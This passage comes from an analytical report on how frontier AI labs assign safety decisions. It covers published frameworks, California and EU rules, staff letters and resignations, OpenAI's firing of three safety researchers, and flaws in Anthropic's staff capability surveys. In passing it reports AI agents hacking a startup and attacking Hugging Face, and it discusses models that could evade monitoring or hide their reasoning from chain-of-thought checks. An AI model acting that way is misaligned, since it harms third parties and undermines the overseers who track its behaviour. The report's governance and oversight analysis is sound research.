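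In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the requirements. Here management was the cautious side, at least on paper, and some engineers may have wanted to carry on. A survey designed on the assumption that engineers always want more caution than their managers would miss them. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

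OpenAI is rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, August 2026) but doesn't appear to have published a successor. The best guide to current practice is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before outside users get access. OpenAI doesn't say in the post who conducts these reviews, but it does say that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

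Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release it covers, so "may" looks like a reduction in the group's role. The word could also only reflect that the new process covers more kinds of decisions, many of which the group never reviewed before. The new framework should show which reading is right.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the report and added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both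 sides agree that senior staff now handle the risks by subject, but they disagree about whether a team still exists.

Either way, the change took no formal decision-making power from the team, because the framework had never given it any. The team's only formal role appears in a separate OpenAI document, which lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it.

The effect on influence could be larger. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. That might matter because, according to OpenAI's own framework, a model with strong cyberattack skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could defeat the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. Specialists who each work on one subject could miss a danger that comes from the combination. But OpenAI says Jain still receives all their work, so one person would be in a position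 to see it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether she has enough time and staff to do so.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that reaches a danger threshold can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework lists examples of governance bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but doesn't specify which one decides in a given case, so an engineer might not be able to tell from it who must approve her safety case.

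Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, gave less detail. It left approval to a leadership team without identifying its members, who could have been the chief executive's deputies or the heads of one product group. A researcher could not reliably use the Aston group's method to score Meta's release decision from that document.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding on a release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the act doesn't specify who should make the release decision, so a company can leave it entirely to the chief executive, as long as it follows its published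 procedure.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to meet this law and the EU's rules. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its section on responsibility names two companies in the OpenAI group, one for California and one for the EU, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how releases are approved. The legal department decides what changes the new framework needs. The document lists several senior officers and the Safety Advisory Group as able to propose changes, but not engineers in general.

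Anthropic meets legal requirements such as California's through frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in version 3.0 of the policy. If the chief executive skipped a step in the policy, that would break a voluntary promise, but it would break California's law only if the company's compliance framework contained the same step.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed about roles. Developers that sign it agree to define who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must assign these responsibilities at levels from the board to the teams doing the work, and provide enough people and money. METR's (2025) template framework follows the code and has a separate part on "Risk responsibility". At OpenAI, the directors of the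 Irish subsidiary have the oversight role for EU purposes.

The code could help engineers indirectly. If a company has to name the owner of each risk, its engineers know whom to persuade, and researchers can compare the named owner with engineers' answers about who decides. But like the California act, the code doesn't reserve any decision for engineers. It is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

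### Reporting a concern

Engineers have gained more rights to report safety concerns than to make safety decisions. Anthropic's staff can take a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The company promises to investigate every complaint and tells the board about all of them each quarter, including those it finds unsubstantiated. Anthropic says that since early 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which may suit an engineer who is uneasy but not ready to accuse anyone.

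OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or its implementation. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. An engineer could use this to learn whether leadership had rejected the group's advice, but the framework gives her no way to reopen the decision.

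All these channels work best when someone has broken a rule. Suppose a manager cuts a safety test from six weeks to two. Neither company's framework sets a length for the test, so the cut probably breaks no rule. If an engineer reports it, the investigator can truthfully reply that the company followed its policy. But she is objecting that the policy allowed a bad decision, and a system for reporting breaches has no good way to handle that.

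California's act adds legal protection, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employer may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

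At a lab where many teams share safety work, an engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance might not count under the act as responsible for assessing it, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported a violation of law. The act also omits independent researchers from its list of recipients, which would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. In the EU, signatories to the code of practice promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

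These protections can increase an engineer's influence by making her more willing to speak, but they don't change who makes the decision. A survey that asked whether staff "have a say" in safety would not separate influence from authority, because an engineer who can safely raise concerns but has no authority could honestly answer yes.

### The ten decisions on paper

The table applies the published rules to the ten sample decisions. "Staff" means the rules let engineers or other experts make the decision, so drafting and advising don't count. "Management" includes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since its members are company leaders. "Shared" means different groups decide different parts.

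| No. | Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing the tests | Staff: in-house experts conduct the risk assessments | Shared: staff develop the tests, and the advisory group approves the threat models behind them |
| 2 | Judging whether a danger threshold is crossed | Management | Management |
| 3 | Judging whether safeguards suffice | Management | Management |
| 4 | Pausing a training run | Management for a whole programme, not stated for a single run | Shared: on-call staff for a single activity after an alert, management for a programme |
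| 5 | Setting how long testing lasts | Not stated | Not stated, though the advisory group can ask for more tests |
| 6 | Accepting residual risk and releasing | Management, or shared with the board and trust if marginal risk is a major argument | Management, though the board can reverse the decision |
| 7 | Sharing findings with an outside evaluator | Shared: management selects reviewers of Risk Reports, and the trust must approve them | Management: the advisory group may seek outside opinions |
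| 8 | Publishing a safety finding | Not stated: Risk Reports must be public, but no one is named to decide on redactions | Not stated |
| 9 | Refusing a customer or use | Management: the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts | Not stated |
| 10 | Declining to work on a task judged unsafe | Not stated | Not stated |

Staff alone hold written authority in only one of the twenty entries, and that entry is weak. Executives who can reject an assessment as inadequate can in effect demand different tests.

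Decisions 2 and 3 are engineering decisions by the textbook's test, but both labs give them to management. This can be proper if the managers follow engineering standards. The rules don't require the person in Jared Kaplan's post to set aside cost and schedule when judging a danger threshold, though Kaplan may well judge it as a scientist would. The same two executives also judge the assessment and decide what it means for the release.

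Where the written rules don't cover a decision, management probably makes it anyway, since employers generally direct their employees' work. The length of a test (decision 5), for example, may depend on whoever sets the launch date. An engineer who answers "don't know" when asked who has authority over it could be giving the most accurate answer available. Researchers can't check engineers' beliefs about such decisions against a written rule, so they would have to ask managers as well.

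The table could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI's replacement framework could change several entries at once. Anyone running a survey should record which policy version applied when people answered.

### One executive or a technical veto

Both labs give top executives the final decision on an ordinary release, and their documents contain much of the case for this. The decision depends on more than test results. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A specialist in biological weapons has no particular expertise in judging that argument. Speed matters too, because a committee that can block decisions by not finishing its work can block urgent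 ones. Giving the decision to one executive also makes it clear to outsiders who is responsible.

OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, but much of the evidence reaches the board through people whom leadership appointed. An executive with a product to sell is also likely to find the argument about less careful rivals convincing. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it requires the board and the trust to approve any Risk Report in which that argument plays a major role.

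Supporters of an independent technical veto see a conflict of interest when the person responsible for the schedule can also waive a safety limit. They argue that such a limit does little to constrain the project. They can cite NASA's technical authorities and the National Society of Professional Engineers' proposal for AI projects. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

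Few people inside a lab could meet that standard, and most of its engineers could not, since they often hold shares in the company. Giving an engineer a veto would add expertise but little independence, unless someone outside management controlled her appointment and pay. She may also be too cautious, since she would be blamed for a disaster but lose little from a needless delay. And she could share her colleagues' blind spots, as NASA's engineers did when they came to accept damaged O-rings.

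A narrower veto would avoid some of these problems. The board could set a safety standard in advance, an independent engineer could judge whether a model met it, and the chief executive could decide whether to release a model that passed. The engineer would have no say over how much risk is worth taking, and the executive couldn't lower the standard to meet a launch date.

That arrangement needs a standard definite enough for someone to apply, and the labs have been moving away from such standards. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of required safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An engineer who could veto a release because she found the argument too weak could block almost any release she disliked, which is the power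 the filibuster clause was written to deny.

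## What frontier lab staff have claimed in letters, resignations and disputes

Open letters, resignations and disputes over dismissals give some evidence of who frontier lab staff think should make safety decisions. No group of staff appears to have publicly asked for a veto over releases.

Staff who object in public may be voicing a concern, asking someone else (such as a chief executive or a government) to make a particular decision, or claiming the decision as their own. Two OpenAI employees only voiced a concern when they warned executives about poor monitoring. To distinguish the three, it helps to ask who would make the decision if the staff got everything they asked for.

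### Three open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, where four of them still worked, and two from Google DeepMind, reports Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. They argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements meant that anyone who spoke out could lose vested equity. The signers asked companies to:

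- stop using agreements that prevent former staff from criticising them
- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed.

If the companies had agreed to every request, management would still have judged the safeguards and approved the releases. The signers mostly wanted a right to speak. Their last request goes further, because an employee who goes public has to judge for herself that the official channels have failed. The signers therefore claim decision 8, publishing a safety finding, but only when those channels have failed. They don't specify who decides what counts as a trade secret.

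One signer, the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said that while at OpenAI he had urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to put more resources into safeguards and ease off on new products. By his account Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed. Kokotajlo argued for different priorities but treated the decision as Altman's to make.

*We Will Not Be Divided* is a letter from early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. In it, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse to let the military use their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The signers left this decision (decision 9, refusing a customer or use) to their leaders and did not ask for a staff vote on military contracts.

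The two uses raise different kinds of objection. An engineer might argue that current models are too unreliable to choose targets, which is a technical judgement. Anyone can object to mass surveillance, and in Davis's terms that objection involves moral autonomy more than professional autonomy.

*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The number of signatures rose from about 1,200 when first reported to 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the signers, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. By early October, 394 of the signers were OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That is a little over a quarter of the total, if the two counts come from about the same time.

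Wang guessed, without giving a source, that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The Glass.ai count of more than 11,000 is little help in checking this because it leaves out Meta, whose staff also signed. Without a reliable staff total for each company, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's employees were more willing to sign than those of other labs.

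Accounts of what the signers wanted also vary. The first reports described a request for the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. Wang wrote that she had asked the government to "pace AI development", while the Wall Street Journal, in *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, described a call for an international effort to slow it. In every version, the signers left the large kind of pause in decision 4 to governments. An obvious reason is that a lab that stops alone can expect its rivals to carry on. The request doesn't cover whether an engineer should be able to stop a single training run.

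Executives also signed the statement, so an engineer and a chief scientist could both support it without agreeing on which of them should decide if they disagreed.

### Two resignations

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and said that his team had struggled to get computing power. In the few months leading up to that August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left. Fortune also reported that arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team often had to be settled by an executive, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

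Computing power for safety work can determine several of the ten sample decisions, though it isn't one of them. A team may be completely free to choose its tests but lack the computing power to run them. Bailyn would say that such a team has operational autonomy within the resources management sets. Leike clearly thought management had set those resources badly. He urged OpenAI to put safety first, which is a request to its leaders, and didn't propose that researchers set the budget.

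METR's report on the Hugging Face attack prompted Jacob Coxon to resign from Anthropic in September 2026. The report shocked him, according to the Wall Street Journal. Days later he resigned with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of caring more about beating rivals than about safety.

After Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed pacing. They had other reasons to do so, including a run of incidents with AI agents. If Coxon's resignation helped, he influenced the pace of development more by leaving than he is known to have done as an employee. But his reported complaint was about executives' priorities, and executives with better priorities would resolve it. Neither he nor Leike is on record as wanting engineers to make the decision instead.

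Resigning is in any case a poor way to claim a decision, because the person who resigns gives up any part in it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Mikita Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for the slowdown that the July signers wanted.

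The background includes a disagreement about chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Researchers read it to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the attack. New designs might make models more capable but let them do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that labs avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He told reporters that he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he also sent Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed.

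Staff also disagreed about METR's investigation, according to the Wall Street Journal. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood had six days. METR brought in Greenblatt to help, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

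On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. A week after the phone searches, OpenAI fired the three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

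| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
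| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

Korbak disputed his dismissal most directly in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted in full. He wrote that he had received no details and nothing in writing, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni also called the stated reasons a pretext.

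OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said they had violated policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. OpenAI has not publicly described the further breach, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

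The researchers sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations".

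OpenAI replied that it agreed on monitorability, would embed outside assessors, and encouraged staff to criticise its decisions. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. But the public reply contained no rules on outside contact. Wang answered, "Let's see how that pans out."

### Where the line lay

These dismissals turned decision 7, sharing findings with an outside evaluator, into an open dispute over jurisdiction, or which occupation controls the work. A safety researcher can see deciding what to tell METR as part of investigating a model, while a security specialist can see the same message as sensitive information that only certain people may send outside the company, and only through certain channels.

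The researchers' account implies that Korbak's role determined which decisions were his to make. Once OpenAI had made him its contact for METR, he could judge what METR needed to know and how to tell them, within whatever policies existed. Korbak and colleagues describe those policies as "being developed in real time", so by their account he had to use his own judgement where the policies had gaps. They also appeal to "working norms", meaning what people at OpenAI had normally done without trouble.

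OpenAI's account implies that written policy had already set a stricter limit. On this view, even an engineer whose job was to talk to METR would have needed an approved channel and permission for the material, so the decision was not left to Korbak's judgement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a clear general policy on secrets but no settled practice for an investigation it has never had to run. OpenAI has not described the breach, which might have nothing to do with evaluators. By Wang's account, her case concerned an executive's inbox, so it would not be a dispute over decision 7. The policies in force that August and the messages would answer many of these questions, but they are not public.

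In effect, the researchers left management to decide whether an evaluator came in and on what terms, and claimed the daily judgements within those terms as their own. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "talking to METR was my job" might suggest. They cited OpenAI's authorisation, the support of senior staff and regular contact with managers, which suggests they thought the decision needed permission. Korbak lost the argument about METR's access and carried on within the narrower limits. None of the researchers has said publicly that OpenAI ordered them to mislead METR, which Davis would consider a much more serious interference than limiting what METR could see.

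To capture all of this, a survey would need to split decision 7 into separate questions about who admits the evaluator, who decides what the evaluator may see, and who chooses how staff communicate with the evaluator.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his account, quoted in *OpenAI #8* (thezvi), he said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material, as colleagues often did, and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. He believed he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. If his description of normal practice is right, researchers were already habitually sharing more than the company would tolerate at least two years before Korbak started talking to METR.

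### Rules for talking to evaluators

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic published the terms on which METR would work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risk.

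Under terms like these, management has decided in advance whether engineers should talk to METR, but each engineer still has to recognise what counts as model architecture.

OpenAI announced its own agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their terms as tighter. The assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to some of the staff. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

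This partly provides the clear rules the researchers had asked for, but it settles most of the questions in the company's favour. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system often fails, the engineer's word is not enough, and whether the public hears about it depends on OpenAI or on Apollo's own tests. There is a reasonable case for this, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it lets the company judge testimony about itself.

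The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported. This would leave more to the engineer, who could choose what to mention without management hearing it.

All three dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI's terms as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators "employee level" access. Balesni recalled that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already committed the company. He was appealing to the chief executive's decision and complaining that the company was not carrying it out.

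### Which of the ten decisions staff have claimed

The table sorts the sample decisions by what staff have said in these letters, resignations and disputes, and in the two OpenAI employees' warning to executives.

| No. | Decision | Position staff have taken in public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing the tests | None |
| 2 | Judging whether a danger threshold is crossed | None |
| 3 | Judging whether safeguards suffice | Concern only: two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring |
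| 4 | Pausing a training run | Handed to governments for an industry-wide slowdown, with nothing on single runs |
| 5 | Setting how long testing lasts | None |
| 6 | Accepting residual risk and releasing | Concern only: Leike and Coxon criticised the companies' priorities |
| 7 | Sharing findings with an outside evaluator | Claimed in part: judgements within terms that management sets |
| 8 | Publishing a safety finding | Claimed in part: when official channels have failed, and without revealing trade secrets |
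| 9 | Refusing a customer or use | Handed to company leaders |
| 10 | Declining to work on a task judged unsafe | None: Leike and Coxon left without publicly claiming a right to refuse work and stay |

Both partial claims concern information. Staff have asked to be able to tell someone what they know, and have mostly let others decide what to do about it. This fits the codes of ethics, which give engineers duties to object and notify but no right to stop a project. It may also reflect what is practical, since an employee can send a message on her own, but a pause or a change of release date needs other people to cooperate.

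Choosing tests and judging whether a score crosses a threshold are among the clearest engineering decisions by the textbook's criterion, yet nobody has publicly claimed them. This does not show that engineers leave them to management. Engineers already do most of the work of choosing tests, so they may have had little to dispute, and arguments about thresholds can be hard to explain in an open letter without revealing confidential results. Staff may well have disputed these decisions inside the labs, but the only record would be in documents and messages they are not free to publish.

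## Where the measures fail

Letters and resignations don't cover the most technical decisions, so researchers have to ask staff inside the labs whether engineers claim those decisions. Anthropic has already surveyed its own engineers on a safety question, though it was about what a model could do rather than who should decide. The answers became a main support for a safety determination, and METR later criticized the survey in detail. Most of the problems could also arise in a survey about authority.

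### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic faced decision 2 when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. Engineers had built automated tests that could rule this out, but the model did too well on most of them for them to help. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests, that its determination "rests primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, so the staff had a lot of influence but no formal authority.

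Anthropic's main question was whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software built around a model to help it carry out tasks). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that conflicted with this one, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

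The survey was also the main evidence in one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% had to tick the same box.
- The survey's title named the threshold, and its first line told staff that their answers were a main input on ruling it in or out. The key question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
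- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the complaint from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the months of public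 use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Even 16 clear noes would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thinking the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If 17% held that view, the chance that 16 people picked at random would all disagree is 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. If the person who never answered meant yes, the limit rises to about 26%. Anthropic would have needed 59 people to all answer no to bring the limit down to 5%. These calculations also assume a random sample, but Anthropic deliberately chose people from a range of roles.

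The survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a different weakness. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), most of the 18 respondents came from the 30 staff who used the company's coding tool most, so they knew the model well but were not typical. But Anthropic did state that the threshold would be ruled out if fewer than half the respondents thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was below threefold. It set no such standard for Opus 4.6, so nobody can tell whether five yeses would have changed the decision.

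METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a "very unlikely" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. A survey of claims would need all of these, and a different kind of follow-up. If a lab asked only the engineers who had claimed the release decision whether they meant it, some would probably withdraw the claim. Researchers should instead follow up with a random selection of all respondents and publish the original answers beside the revised ones.

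### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic ran a similar survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It reported that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. The company suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, but didn't hold one this time. It called the results consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level employee. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such reports, objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out replacement, which they did not.

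By then Anthropic relied less on the survey and based its determination mainly on a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked with the model. One executive's impression of staff experience may well have been better informed than a count of 18 tick-box answers, but it is even harder for outsiders to check.

For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic again gave most weight to its staff's day-to-day use of the model. It added an index of benchmark scores and some internal measures of research speed that it publishes only in part. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it also reported results from CoBench, a test that gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date. Graders check whether the model can find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model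 able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

These changes did not settle the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Still, CoBench has one advantage over any survey because it compares a judgement with a record of what happened, and a study of who makes safety decisions could do the same.

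### People who don't answer

Anthropic could choose its respondents. An outsider would have to invite people, and most would probably ignore the invitation.

Suppose 10% of a lab's engineers answer a survey, and 80% of them claim decisions about safeguards as their own professional judgement. The true share among all the lab's engineers could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the others would claim these decisions, to 98%, if all of them would. The survey data can't narrow that range, so reporting the result as "80% of engineers" assumes that the engineers who didn't respond would have answered in the same proportions as those who did.

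The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of people who didn't answer. In the 2022 survey of Boeing's delegated engineers, 71% responded and 14% of those reported interference, so the true share among everyone surveyed was between 10% and 39%. This range is wide, but all of it is below half.

Researchers can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption about the engineers who didn't respond. If between 40% and 80% of them would claim the decision, the true share in the first example is between 44% and 80%. Researchers could test that assumption by sending a single question to a random group of people who ignored the first invitation. Paying participants may raise the response rate less than researchers would hope. In a 2026 survey of technical workers, METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each, but only about 2% of the people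 it emailed took part.

Participants can also leave things out. In one of METR's productivity studies, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks where AI probably helped most, which METR (2026) expected to lower its estimate. An engineer describing past disagreements might likewise leave out the most serious one, because colleagues would recognise it.

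### Fear of the employer

Anthropic knew who had given the answers, so it could message five people about theirs. Identifying respondents does little harm when the questions are about a model's ability. But some engineers will give a safer answer, or none, when asked whether managers should have the last word, especially after OpenAI's dismissals.

An outside researcher who promises anonymity has trouble confirming that respondents work at a lab. The AI Whistleblower Initiative relies partly on questions that only an insider could answer. One-time codes would be more reliable. The researcher could print a different code on each of 500 cards, seal them in identical envelopes, and have every engineer at the lab take one from a box. The lab would know who took an envelope but not which code was inside, and the researcher could check that a code was valid without learning who used it. This works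 only if the lab doesn't monitor its network to see who fills in the form, so people should answer on their own devices. The researcher should also publish nothing about groups of fewer than about ten people, since members of a team of four can easily work out who said what.

For the most sensitive questions, such as "Have you kept quiet about a safety disagreement because you feared for your job?", the researcher could add a coin toss. Each engineer tosses a coin in private, answers yes on heads, and tells the truth on tails. Nobody can hold a yes against an engineer, because it may only mean heads. If 60% of 200 engineers say yes, about 50% did so because the coin came up heads. The other 10% came from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of the engineers have kept quiet. This estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 6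 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

### Engineers who are also managers

Researchers usually deal with unclear job titles by letting respondents classify themselves, but a research manager who still runs tests can truthfully choose either engineer or manager. In an invented example, a lab has 40 technical staff. Of the 24 who supervise nobody, 18 think engineers should judge whether safeguards suffice, but only 4 of the 16 research managers agree. If the researcher counts all 40 as engineers, 55% claim the decision. Leaving out the managers raises the figure to 75%, so a newspaper could report either a divided workforce or a clear consensus, depending on how the researcher classified the managers.

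The researcher should record whether each person ran tests, supervised people who ran them, or helped make the decision in the most recent release, and publish each group's results separately. Anyone who did more than one of these should be in a separate group. Their answers are useful because they have seen the same decision in more than one role, and averaging them with everyone else's would hide that.

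### What engineers do under a deadline

Engineers can claim a decision on a questionnaire without facing any consequences. METR ran into a similar problem when it asked technical workers how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but some people named more than their entire estimated pay. METR considered the evidence weak and suggested actually taking the tools away from some respondents, so that careless answers would have consequences.

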